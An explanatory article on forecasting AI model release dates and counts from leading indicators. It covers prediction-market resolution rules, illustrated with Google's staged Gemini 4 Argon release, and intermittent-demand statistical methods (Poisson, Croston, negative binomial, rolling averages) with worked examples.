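# Forecasting AI Model Releases and Deployment Milestones from Leading Indicators

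## What a release or deployment forecast has to answer

Short-range AI forecasting estimates when, or how often, particular events in the AI industry will happen over the next few days to several months. Forecasters estimate, for example, when a company will release a new model, how many models it will release in a quarter, when a model will set a record score on a capability test, or when a company will announce a particular user total. Much of this forecasting happens in public on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Software firms and regulators that plan around new models face the same questions in private.

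One forecasting question in 2026 was whether Google would release Gemini 4, the next generation of its main AI model, by 31 October. Traders on Polymarket, one of the larger prediction markets, could buy contracts on that deadline and several others. Forecasters have to define "release" before they can assign a probability, because Google gave people access to the model in stages.

### The stages of a release

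A release can have up to four stages. At the announcement, the company tells the public that the model exists. During restricted access, it lets selected outsiders use the model. In a preview, a wide public can use the model, but the company labels it unfinished and may still change it. At general availability, the company offers it as a regular product. Companies skip stages, merge them and sometimes give them other names.

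Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the first model of the new generation on Google's blog at 20:00 UTC on 30 September, as "rolling out soon". According to Google's statement, published in Greek in InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), thousands of Google employees were already using Argon, and selected partners would test it through a programme named Fairwind. A wider release would follow, starting with customers who pay for the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) and subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive plan. Google gave no date for the wider release, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

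The date came two weeks later, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) published a second post, also headed *Gemini 4 Argon*, on 13 October at 16:00 UTC. Its web page was titled "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone", but access was limited to paying customers. Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reproduces a post of the same day by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, who listed the groups with access as developers and enterprises on the paid tier of the API and subscribers to the Ultra and Pro plans. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that users of the free Gemini app still had to wait.

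An event, in forecasting, is a dated occurrence that a question's rules can settle. The resolution rule is the wording that decides whether the event has happened, and on what date. Argon has a different date under each of four reasonable rules:

| Resolution rule | Date for Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|
| Google announces the model | 30 September 2026 |
| Some outside organisation can use it | 30 September or early October |
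| Anyone willing to pay can use it | 13 October |
| Anyone can use it for nothing | Not by 13 October |

The second row is vague because press accounts differ on when the Fairwind partners first got access. Business Today dates it to the announcement, while Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* dates it to October. Restricted access often begins without a public timestamp, so a forecast question about it can be hard to settle even afterward.

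For a deadline of 5 October, then, the right answer was "yes" under the announcement rule and "no" under the paid-access rule, so a forecaster who knew Google's plans perfectly could still have lost money by misreading the contract. Polymarket's *Gemini 4.0 released by June 30, 2026?* requires Google to have announced the model as accessible to the general public. The fuller copy of the rules on Orrery, a site that tracks such contracts, counts an open beta or an open waiting list but not private access. The natural date under that wording is 13 October. However, the first sentence of Orrery's copy refers to "Gemini 4.0 Flash", while the later sentences refer only to "Gemini 4.0". Flash is Google's label for its lighter models, so a trader who took the first sentence literally could have argued that Argon did not count.

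Unlike the later model Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a stage that Google labelled a preview. Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini 3.1 Pro in Preview With Verified Reasoning Gains* reports that developers got the preview on the day paying subscribers got the model in the Gemini app. The research organisation Epoch AI gives that day, 19 February 2026, as the release date in its model catalogue entry, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Using this catalogue to forecast general availability therefore mixes two kinds of date, and other release trackers use their own conventions.

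Smaller discrepancies matter when a contract depends on the exact day. In Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), posted on Tuesday 13 October, a reader quoted a Reuters report that Google had released the model "on Wednesday". Time zones can also change the date. When Google announced Argon on the evening of 30 September UTC, it was already 1 October in India and Japan. The rules in Accrue's *What day will Gemini 3.0 be released?* settle this by using US Eastern Time.

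A rule may require that an event be announced, not just happen, before the deadline. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes a case from outside AI. On 1 June, the company Strategy disclosed that it had sold bitcoin during the previous week. Trading was still open, so Hunter Guo, a student in London, bought contracts that would pay if Strategy sold any by 31 May. Polymarket then added a note that the disclosure did not count because it came after 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May, and Guo lost $35,000. The same problem exists with AI models, which companies use internally or share with partners before announcing them.

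### Four forms of question

Most questions about releases and deployment take one of four forms, and the form determines which method fits.

The first form of question asks for a date, as in "What day will Gemini 3.0 be released?" Markets usually split such a question into yes-or-no contracts. Some list a contract for each day, of which only one can pay. Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Pro model be released on September 8* is one of these, priced at 1 cent. Others use a deadline ladder, a set of questions on one event with successive deadlines. Either way, the forecaster has to allow for the possibility that the release never happens. According to Engadget, Google was supposed to launch a model named Gemini 3.5 Pro but moved on and released Argon instead.

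The second form is a count over a set period, such as the number of model cards that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, will publish or update in December 2026. A model card is a short document on how a company designed and evaluated a model, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists its cards with their dates. These counts tend to be small, and in some months they are zero.

Other questions are about a rolling average on a given day, which is the mean over a fixed number of the most recent days, recomputed daily. An example is the average number of requests per day that developers send to Argon through a particular service over the seven days ending on 30 November. Two days before that period ends, five of the seven daily values are known and only the other two need a forecast.

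The last form of question is whether something will pass a threshold by a deadline, such as "Will any model reach 175 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 31 December 2026?" Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests into one score, and the best score in the catalogue is 173. Answering the question requires forecasting when the next strong model will arrive, how well it will do, and whether Epoch will have tested it by the deadline. Rankings on the index change quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a score of 156, ranked third of 161 models on its release and has since slipped to 38th of 240.

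### From a question to a probability

A forecast usually starts from a base rate, which is how often events that meet the question's resolution rule have happened per unit of time or per opportunity. A base rate for announcements is therefore of little use for a question about paid access.

The forecaster then looks for leading indicators, which are observable changes that tend to come before the event. 9to5Google (2026) reported that in late July 2026 Pichai said Google wanted to compete "where the frontier will be when Gemini 4 comes out" and was putting much of its computing power into that. The report appeared 66 days before Google announced Argon and 79 days before paying customers could use it. A remark like this is good evidence that a model is on the way, but it doesn't help much in predicting the month. Technical traces can mislead in their details. Before the release, the software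 vendor MindStudio blogged about a reported reference to a "Gemini 4 Flash" preview in Google's developer software, but the model Google released was Argon.

The forecast is a predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities a forecaster gives to every possible outcome. The market contracts on Gemini 4, each with a different release deadline, give a rough one. If prices are taken at face value, a contract that pays $1 and trades at 9 cents implies a 9% chance. MindStudio reported prices equivalent to a 68% chance of release by 31 October and an 85% chance by 30 November, which implies a 17% chance of release in November and a 15% chance of a later release or none. MindStudio added that these odds roughly matched analysts' expectations of a launch in November or December. That cannot be right, because the prices implied a 68% chance of release before November. Google opened the model to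 paying customers in October, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether 68% was the right probability.

A range summarizes a distribution as an interval with a stated probability. An 80% range usually runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the forecaster expects a 10% chance that the outcome falls below it and a 10% chance that it falls above it. A forecast such as "probably in the autumn", or an interval without a probability, cannot be scored.

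### Why days and months need their own methods

Forecasts of AI decades ahead concern events that have never happened, such as the arrival of a system that can do every kind of office work. With no past cases from which to calculate a rate, forecasters rely on long trends in computing power and investment, surveys of experts, and theories of how progress works. They may wait twenty years to learn whether they were right.

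A forecaster predicting Google's next model release days or months ahead can use the public dates of its many past releases. The next model may already exist, with thousands of employees using it. The thirteen days between Argon's announcement and its paid release would not matter to a forecast for the 2040s, but they can decide the answer to a question about October. Forecasters also get their results within weeks, so they can check whether events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Long trends still matter over months for questions about capability scores, because they affect how high the next model is likely to score.

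The forecaster first collects past events that meet the question's rule and computes their rate. That rate gives a probability that the event will have happened by each possible date. The forecaster then adjusts the probability for signs specific to the case, such as executives' remarks or market prices, and finally combines everything into one range.

### The Poisson distribution

Turning a rate into probabilities requires a model of how events fall in time, and the simplest is the Poisson distribution. It applies when events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If λ (lambda) is the average number of events in a window, the probability of exactly k events is

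P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1).

Google DeepMind's list can supply the rate. Its seven latest entries carry dates from 26 August to 5 November 2026, a span of 71 days. Since the span begins with an entry, the entry that starts the clock does not count, which leaves six in 71 days, or about 2.5 in 30 days. (Counting all seven would inflate the rate.) With λ = 2.5, the probability of no entry in the next 30 days is e^(−2.5), about 8%. For exactly two entries it is 2.5² × 0.082 / 2, about 26%. The whole distribution is:

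| Entries in 30 days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 21% | 26% | 21% | 13% | 11% |

Because counts are whole numbers, a range rarely has a probability of exactly 80%, but "one to four" comes close, at 81%. The formula also works for deadlines. At the same rate, λ is 0.83 for ten days, so the chance of at least one entry is 1 − e^(−0.83), or 57%.

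These figures are too confident. Six events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The standard error of a Poisson count is roughly its square root, here about 2.4, so a true rate anywhere between 1.5 and 3.6 a month is plausible. Assuming a constant rate is reasonable over a month but not over twenty years, when it would yield about 600 entries. The list also gives only the date of each card's latest publication or update, so when Google revises a card, the old entry drops out of the count.

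Forecasters also have to decide what to count. The 26 August entry covers three audio models and the 24 September entry covers four. The period has seven events if they count cards and twelve if they count models, with seven of the twelve falling on those two days. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but counts of events that arrive in bunches usually have a larger variance. This overdispersion makes Poisson ranges too narrow.

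## Forecasting counts that arrive in lumps

Stock managers also have to forecast uneven counts. A warehouse may go weeks without an order for a particular gearbox and then receive an order for five. Researchers in inventory management call this intermittent demand, and since the 1970s they have developed methods for forecasting it from past counts alone. A forecaster can apply these methods unchanged to a list of AI releases, but how well they work depends on whether releases arrive the way orders do.

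Suppose that a laboratory's releases over twelve weeks number

0, 0, 3, 0, 1, 0, 0, 5, 0, 2, 0, 1

This invented series is a lumpy count, with many zeros or low values and occasional large ones. The total over 12 weeks is 12, so the mean is 1 per week. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 28, and dividing by 11 gives a sample variance of about 2.5. A Poisson distribution with the same mean would have a variance of 1, so the series is overdispersed.

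### Why ordinary smoothing fails

Simple exponential smoothing is a standard way to forecast from recent data. After each week the forecaster updates an estimate:

new estimate = α × latest count + (1 − α) × previous estimate

The smoothing constant α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value gives recent weeks more weight. Each week's estimate is the forecast for the next week. With α = 0.2 and a starting estimate of 1, the estimate falls to 0.80 after the first empty week and 0.64 after the second. The three releases in week 3 raise it to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 1.11.

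| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| Releases | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The lowest forecast, 0.58, was for the week with five releases, and the highest, 1.47, was for the empty week that followed. The forecast averaged 0.87 for the five weeks that had releases and 1.18 for the weeks immediately after them.

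Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, call the overestimate after an event issue-point bias. It is costly for a warehouse because managers usually reorder just after stock has gone out. Croston (1972), in *Forecasting and Stock Control for Intermittent Demands*, calculated that when customers order a constant quantity at fixed intervals, smoothing can make a firm hold up to twice the stock it needs.

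The textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* distinguishes two situations, and a forecast that falls while no orders arrive is wrong in both. If a few customers reorder whenever they run out, an order becomes more likely as the wait grows, so the forecast should rise. If many customers buy rarely and independently, the length of the wait doesn't help predict the next order, so the forecast should stay level.

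### Croston's method

Croston's remedy was to estimate two quantities separately: how large an event is when it comes, and how many periods pass between events. In terms of weekly releases, the method has four steps:

1. In a week with no releases, change nothing.
2. In a week with releases, update the size estimate: new size = α × this week's count + (1 − α) × old size.
3. Update the interval estimate in the same way, using the number of weeks since the last week with releases. Two consecutive weeks with releases have an interval of 1.
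4. Divide the size by the interval to get the forecast per week.

Starting from the first event, with α = 0.2 for both estimates, the invented series gives:

| Week | Size | Interval | Size estimate | Interval estimate | Forecast per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.60 | 2.80 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 3.08 | 2.84 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.86 | 2.67 | 1.07 |
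| 12 | 1 | 2 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 0.98 |

The forecast now stays between 0.93 and 1.08, and it does not sink during the empty weeks 6 and 7.

The textbook chapter counts only the empty periods between events, so each interval is one period shorter than in step 3. This reduces the average interval in the series from 2.4 to 1.4. Dividing the average size of 2.4 by 1.4 gives 1.7 releases a week, far above the true mean of 1.

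Croston's method forecasts an average rate, so it cannot be used to predict which weeks will have releases. A forecast of one release a week for five weeks may describe a period in which all five releases come in a single week.

### Correcting the bias

Croston's forecast is slightly too high on average because it divides by an uncertain estimate of the interval between nonzero counts. Suppose the true interval is 3 weeks and the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The average of 1/2 and 1/4 is 0.375, but the correct rate is 1/3, or about 0.333.

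Syntetos and Boylan removed most of this bias in 2005 by multiplying Croston's forecast by (1 − β/2), where β is the smoothing constant for the interval. The factor comes from the variance of the smoothed interval. If each week has the same chance of an event and the average interval is T, Croston's forecast is too high by a proportion of roughly

β / (2 − β) × (T − 1) / T

For long intervals and small β this is close to β/2. When there is an event every week, T is 1 and the bias is zero, so the correction makes the forecast too low. A variant by Syntetos, which Prestwich, Tarim and colleagues (2013), in *Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing*, set out alongside the others, fixes this by also subtracting β/2 from the interval:

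forecast = (1 − β/2) × size / (interval − β/2)

In the example, β is 0.2 and the average interval is 2.4, so the expected bias is about 6%. The Syntetos–Boylan correction cuts the forecast by 10%, from 0.98 to 0.88, which is too much. The variant gives 0.92. Over four weeks, the two corrected forecasts differ by less than a fifth of a release, which is very small compared with the uncertainty in the number of releases.

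### When nothing happens for a long time

Croston's method updates only when an event occurs, so the forecast for a discontinued product stays at its last value forever. One firm Prestwich worked with had to add its own rule to the method, forecasting zero for any item with no demand for two years.

Teunter, Syntetos and Babai dealt with the problem by smoothing the probability of an event instead of the interval between events. They update the probability every week, using 1 for a week with an event and 0 for a week without one, and multiply it by the estimated size to get the forecast. During a long run of weeks without events, the forecast shrinks by the same proportion each week.

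Prestwich and colleagues proposed a slower decline. They treat the estimated interval as prior evidence and each empty week as a little new evidence against it, which leads to

forecast = size / (interval + β × (w − 1) / 2)

where w is the number of empty weeks since the last event. If the laboratory in the example released nothing more after week 12, the forecasts per week would be as follows, with β = 0.2 and each method starting from Croston's final estimates:

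| Empty weeks | Croston | Teunter, Syntetos and Babai | Prestwich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| 26 | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.49 |

The faster decline is right if a gap in releases usually means that the product line has ended. For a company that is still training models, four weeks without a release are weak evidence that it has stopped releasing them, so a fall from 0.98 to 0.40 is too steep. None of these methods can raise the forecast as the wait grows. Doing so requires a renewal process, in which the chance of an event depends on the time since the last one.

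### Classifying a series

Forecasters often sort series into four classes before choosing a method. They use the average interval between events and the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance of the event sizes divided by the square of their mean, leaving out the empty periods. Wang, Kang and Petropoulos (2023), in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand*, give the usual cut-offs, which Syntetos, Boylan and Croston proposed in 2005:

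| | Squared coefficient of variation below 0.49 | Above 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval below 1.32 | Smooth | Erratic |
| Average interval above 1.32 | Intermittent | Lumpy |

"Lumpy" has a narrower meaning here, because the sizes must also vary a lot. The scheme's recommended methods are Croston's original method for smooth series and the corrected version for the other classes.

The five events in the example have sizes 3, 1, 5, 2 and 1, with a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 2.8. The squared coefficient of variation is 2.8 / 5.76 = 0.486, which narrowly classifies the series as intermittent. If week 8 had six releases instead of five, the figure would be 0.64 and the series would be lumpy. A label that one release can change is a poor basis for choosing a method, though this may not matter much, since Wang and colleagues found almost the same ranking of methods in all four classes.

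### Counting over longer periods

Temporal aggregation avoids many of the zeros by adding up the counts over longer periods. *Reframing demand forecasting* (Rožanec and Mladenić, 2021) describes the standard procedure, in which the forecaster adds the series up into blocks, forecasts the next block with an ordinary method, and divides the result back into the original periods if necessary.

Grouped into four-week blocks, the example becomes 3, 6, 3. No zeros remain, and the average, 4, is the forecast for the next four weeks. Since forecast questions usually ask about a month or a quarter, the last stage is often unnecessary. The disadvantage is that twelve observations have become three.

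Overlapping blocks lose less information. Weeks 1–4, 2–5, 3–6 and so on give nine totals: 3, 4, 4, 1, 6, 5, 7, 7, 3. Neighbouring blocks share three of their four weeks, so the nine totals are far from independent. Overlapping also gives less weight to the ends of the series. Week 8, with its five releases, is in four blocks and week 12 is in only one, which raises the average from 4 to 4.4. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, overlapping blocks generally do better unless the history is short.

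A forecaster can also average forecasts made with several block lengths. Petropoulos and Kourentzes found in 2015 that this gave good results, while averaging several standard methods did not directly improve accuracy.

### From an average to a distribution

An average is not enough to answer a question such as "Will there be at least eight releases in the next four weeks?" The usual measures also don't provide a fair test of an average. In the example, forecasting zero every week is useless, but it has a lower average absolute error (1.00) than forecasting the true mean of 1 (1.17) because most weeks have no releases.

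A predictive distribution avoids this problem. The Poisson distribution is the simplest choice, but it does not fit the example well. With λ = 1, it gives a 37% chance of a week with no releases, but 7 of the 12 weeks (58%) had none. It also implies a week with five or more releases about once in five years.

The negative binomial distribution has a second parameter, which lets the variance exceed the mean:

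P(k) = Γ(r + k) / (k! × Γ(r)) × pʳ × (1 − p)ᵏ

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The parameter p is the mean divided by the variance, and r is the mean times p / (1 − p). This distribution suits events that arrive in batches. If the number of orders is Poisson and the size of each order follows what statisticians call a logarithmic distribution, the total is exactly negative binomial. It also suits a Poisson process whose rate varies from one period to another.

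For the example, p = 1 / 2.5 = 0.4 and r = 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667 per week. If the weeks are independent, r adds up across them and p stays the same, so r = 2.667 for four weeks. The probabilities then follow one from another:

- P(0) = 0.4^2.667 = 0.087
- P(1) = P(0) × r × 0.6 = 0.139
- P(2) = P(1) × (r + 1) / 2 × 0.6 = 0.153
- in general, P(k + 1) = P(k) × (r + k) / (k + 1) × 0.6

The cumulative probabilities for the four-week total, beside those of a Poisson distribution with λ = 4, are:

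| At most | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson (%) | 1.8 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 43.3 | 62.9 | 78.5 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 99.7 |
| Negative binomial (%) | 8.7 | 22.6 | 37.9 | 52.1 | 64.3 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 86.9 | 90.9 | 93.8 | 95.8 |

The 5th and 95th percentiles are the smallest counts whose cumulative probabilities reach 5% and 95%. The range between them is 1 to 8 for the Poisson model and 0 to 10 for the negative binomial.

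Zero-inflated models assume two kinds of week. With probability π the week is closed and nothing can happen, for instance because of a holiday. Otherwise the count is Poisson:

P(0) = π + (1 − π) × e^(−λ)

P(k) = (1 − π) × λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!, for k of 1 or more

The mean is (1 − π)λ and the variance is the mean times (1 + πλ). If the mean is 1 and the variance is 2.5, then πλ = 1.5, so λ = 2.5 and π = 0.6.

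A hurdle model also treats empty weeks separately, but its active weeks always have at least one event. In the hurdle shifted Poisson, a week is empty with probability q and otherwise has one event plus a Poisson number of extra ones, so P(0) = q and P(k) = (1 − q) × λ^(k−1) × e^(−λ) / (k − 1)! for k of 1 or more. Here q is 7/12 and λ is 1.4, the average number of events in an active week minus one. Like Croston's method, the model uses how often active weeks occur and how many events they have on average.

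| | Poisson | Negative binomial | Zero-inflated Poisson | Hurdle shifted Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty week (observed: 58%) | 37% | 54% | 63% | 58% |
| No release in four weeks | 2% | 9% | 16% | 12% |
| Ten or more in four weeks | 1% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| 5th to 95th percentile, four weeks | 1 to 8 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 9 |

The three overdispersed models give similar ranges but differ more on the probability of no releases, so the choice among them matters most when the question is whether there will be any release at all. All four models assume that weeks are independent. Under that assumption, four-week totals in the example would have a variance of about 10, but the three observed totals of 3, 6 and 3 have a variance of only 3. This may be chance, since there are only three totals, or busy and quiet weeks may offset each other, in which case the range of 0 to 10 is too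 wide.

Bootstrapping estimates the range of likely totals by drawing past values at random many times, rather than by using a formula. With only five past events, plain resampling can never produce a week with more than five releases, so some versions add random variation to the sizes they draw.

### What the comparisons found

*Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items* (Snyder, Ord and Beaumont, 2010) tested predictive distributions on monthly demand for 1,046 parts from a US car manufacturer, fitting each model to 45 months of data and scoring it on the next six. On average, orders were 2.5 months apart and the variance was 1.9 times the mean.

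The table shows percentage improvements over a Poisson model with a constant mean, using two scores. The likelihood score depends on the probability the model gave to what happened, and the discrete ranked probability score depends on how far the whole forecast distribution was from the outcome. In the models with a "moving" mean, exponential smoothing updates the mean each month.

| Model | Likelihood, one month ahead | Ranked score, one month ahead | Ranked score, six-month total |
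|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle shifted Poisson, constant mean | 12.0 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| Negative binomial, constant mean | 14.5 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Poisson, moving mean | 10.2 | 18.4 | 38.2 |
| Croston's method, adapted to give a distribution | 15.8 | 18.5 | 28.2 |
| Negative binomial, moving mean | 20.1 | 26.9 | 44.2 |

The negative binomial with a moving mean did best on all three measures in this table. For the six-month total, letting the mean move helped much more than changing the distribution. In earlier tests on the same parts, a zero-inflated Poisson did worse than the negative binomial. When Snyder and colleagues compared only point forecasts by absolute error, forecasting zero for every part in every month did best, as in the example above.

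These results may not contradict the textbook chapter's claim that no method has consistently beaten Croston's with the Syntetos–Boylan correction. The chapter is mainly about point forecasts, and the adapted Croston method in the car-parts study did not include the correction.

Prestwich and colleagues ran each method 100 times on 120 periods of simulated demand. When the chance of an order was constant, the Syntetos–Boylan correction performed very well. The method of Teunter, Syntetos and Babai did best when that chance fell steadily to zero, and its advantage grew when demand stopped suddenly halfway through. Small smoothing constants suited stable demand and large ones suited changing demand, so a forecaster has to judge whether demand is stable before choosing the constant.

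Combining forecasts is the subject of the largest of these studies. Wang and colleagues took 28,903 series of daily sales at ten Walmart stores, in which about 60% of the values were zero, and forecast the last 28 days. They used nine methods, among them Poisson and negative binomial models, two bootstraps, two machine-learning methods and two general-purpose time-series methods. They then averaged the nine distributions with equal weights:

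F(k) = (F₁(k) + F₂(k) + … + F₉(k)) / 9

where F(k) is the probability of at most k sales. The average had a logarithmic score of 1.706, where lower is better, against 2.961 for the best single method and 7.434 for the Poisson model. It also did slightly better than any single method on the Brier score, which is based on squared differences between probabilities and outcomes. On the ranked probability score it lost, with 1.124 against 1.027 for the best single method.

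Some of the gain on the logarithmic score probably comes from the study's design. The researchers converted each forecast into percentiles and gave no probability to values above the 99th. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecast that gave almost no probability to what happened. An average of nine forecasts gives an outcome almost no probability only when all nine do. That protection is still useful to a forecaster who doesn't know which model is right. Weights chosen to optimize the logarithmic score on earlier data did worse on that score than equal weights, 1.787 against 1.706.

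In the example, averaging the Poisson, negative binomial and zero-inflated models gives a 9% chance of no release in four weeks and a 4% chance of ten or more. The forecast range is 0 to 9 releases.

### How far this carries over to AI releases

The biggest difference is the amount of data. Demand studies use hundreds or thousands of series, and Syntetos, Babai and Gardner (2015) used more than 7,000. A laboratory has one short history. The car-parts study included only parts with at least ten months of positive demand, so the example, with five active weeks, would not have qualified. Prestwich and colleagues ran each method for 10,000 periods before scoring it, or about 190 years if each period were a week.

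Snyder and colleagues warn that fitting these models by maximum likelihood on a single series, the usual method, is ineffective for items with little history. The example shows why, since leaving out the week with five releases lowers the ratio of variance to mean from 2.5 to 1.7. The mean also has a standard error of √(2.5 / 12), or about 0.46 releases a week. Over four weeks this adds about 3.3 to the variance of 10, and a negative binomial with the larger variance gives a range of 0 to 11. A smoothing constant estimated from five events would be mostly noise, so a plain average is as good a starting point as any.

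One remedy is to use information from other series. Rožanec and Mladenić tested this on 516 three-year series of daily demand from European car-industry manufacturers. Models trained on many series together were best at predicting whether there would be an order, and simple exponential smoothing was enough to predict its size. An AI forecaster could similarly take the average rate from the laboratory's own record and estimate the ratio of variance to mean from the releases of several laboratories combined. However, there are perhaps a dozen comparable laboratories, and their histories are not independent because they watch each other's launches.

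Croston's method assumes that the size of an event does not depend on the wait before it. A laboratory that holds models back for a big launch would break this assumption. In the example, the three-week waits ended in 3 and 5 releases, and the two-week waits ended in 1, 2 and 1. Five events are too few to establish a pattern, but a forecaster who sees one in real data should not treat size and wait separately.

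The assumption that an event is equally likely in every period is also doubtful. According to *A comparison of methods for forecasting intermittent demand* (2008), it often fails even for ordinary demand. A laboratory is more like a single customer with a schedule than a crowd of independent buyers, so the time since its last release probably helps predict the next one, but Croston's method ignores it. The comparison to independent buyers fits better when the count covers many companies, such as all developers' releases in a month.

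Methods with a declining forecast suit counts of releases in a single product line. Google skipped Gemini 3.5 Pro and moved on to the next generation, so a forecaster counting releases in the 3.5 series would have needed a rate that could fall to zero. A gap in that series is weak evidence of how many models Google will release in total.

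## Forecasting a rolling average a few days ahead

A rolling average a few days ahead is easier to forecast than next month's releases, because its window often includes days that have already passed.

### The days already known

Let x(t) be the value on day t. The 7-day average on that day is

A(t) = (x(t) + x(t−1) + … + x(t−6)) / 7

Suppose today is day t and the question is about A(t+h), with h between 1 and 7. That average covers 7 − h days that are over and h days that are not. Let K be the sum of the known days. If the remaining days vary independently around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, then

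forecast = (K + hμ) / 7

standard deviation = σ√h / 7

The √h appears because the variances of independent days add. The total over h days therefore has variance hσ² and standard deviation σ√h, and dividing the total by 7 divides its standard deviation by 7.

As an invented example, a service received 52, 47, 55, 49, 58, 61 and 56 thousand requests over the past seven days, an average of 54. Take μ as 54 and σ as 6. In three days the window will have lost the first three values and kept the last four, which add up to 224. The forecast is (224 + 3 × 54) / 7 = 55.1, with a standard deviation of 6 × √3 / 7 = 1.5. The other horizons work the same way:

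| Days ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 54.3 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 55.9 | 55.3 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 80% range | 53.2–55.4 | 53.7–56.8 | 53.2–57.0 | 53.7–58.1 | 52.8–57.7 | 51.6–57.0 | 51.1–56.9 |

The forecast rises over the next few days because the forecaster expects ordinary days to replace the quiet ones about to leave the window. This method gives an 11% chance that the average will be at least 57 in three days. Centring the same distribution on today's average of 54 would give 2%.

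Working backward from the target is often quicker. For the rolling average to reach a target T, the remaining h days must average (7T − K) / h. For tomorrow's average to reach 57 thousand requests, tomorrow would need 73 thousand, more than three standard deviations above the mean.

The table treats μ as known. If the forecaster estimated it from 28 days of data, the estimate has a standard error of 6 / √28, or 1.1. An error in μ affects every remaining day in the same direction, so it adds h² × 1.1² to the variance of their total. This raises the standard deviation of the average from 1.5 to 1.6 at three days and from 2.3 to 2.5 at seven. Beyond seven days, the window contains no known values, and the uncertainty about μ matters more and more.

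### Changes that are already decided

From one day to the next, the average gains one day and loses another:

A(t+1) − A(t) = (x(t+1) − x(t−6)) / 7

The forecaster already knows x(t−6). Suppose the service above normally gets 54 thousand requests a day but gets 110 thousand on the day a new model launches. The average jumps by 8 thousand, stays there for a week, and falls by 8 thousand when the launch day leaves the window. Someone looking only at the chart might conclude that users lost interest after a week, even though daily use returned to normal on the second day.

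Two averages k days apart share 7 − k days. If the days are independent, the covariance of the two averages is (7 − k)σ² / 49 and the variance of each is 7σ² / 49. Their correlation is therefore

1 − k/7

for k up to 7. This is 0.86 for consecutive days and 0.57 for averages three days apart, even though no day has any influence on another.

This overlap produces apparent trends. In a series of independent daily values, the chance of four rises in a row at a given point is 1 in 120, because only one of the 120 possible orderings of five values rises throughout. In the 7-day average of the same series, the chance is 1 in 16, because each change depends on a different pair of days and so is independently as likely to be a rise as a fall. Four straight rises are therefore weaker evidence of growth in the average than in the daily values.

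The rises don't help predict the next change either. Changes less than seven days apart are independent, but changes exactly seven days apart have a correlation of −0.5, because a high daily value raises the average when it enters the window and lowers it when it leaves.

Trend lines have the same problem. Twenty-eight daily values of a seven-day average contain only four windows that do not overlap, but standard software treats them as 28 independent observations and reports far too small an error. Comparing today's average with the one from seven days earlier is safer because the two share no days. If the underlying level has not changed, the difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2/7), or 3.2 thousand in the example.

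### Weekdays and runs of busy days

Suppose the service gets 60 thousand requests on a weekday and 39 thousand on a Saturday or Sunday, which still averages 54. On Friday evening, a forecaster who enters 54 for each of the two remaining days overstates Sunday's seven-day average by 30 / 7, or 4.3 thousand, which is several times the standard deviation of 1.2. For each remaining day, the forecaster should instead use the mean for that day of the week, and should measure σ around those means, since the gap between weekdays and weekends would otherwise inflate it from 6 to about 11.

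A 7-day average removes the weekly pattern, because every window contains each weekday once. Zhu, in *Smoothing Signals for Decision Sensemaking*, gives this as a reason analysts plotted 7-day averages of COVID-19 cases in 2020, when weekend effects and late reports made the daily counts jagged. Some of the pattern remains if the window isn't a whole number of weeks. For example, Reuters (2026) compared one Tuesday's ship traffic with a 10-day average, which contains three of the weekdays twice. A 7-day average doesn't remove monthly cycles. Maritime Data noted in June 2025 that crude oil exports from the Gulf commonly slow in the second half of the month.

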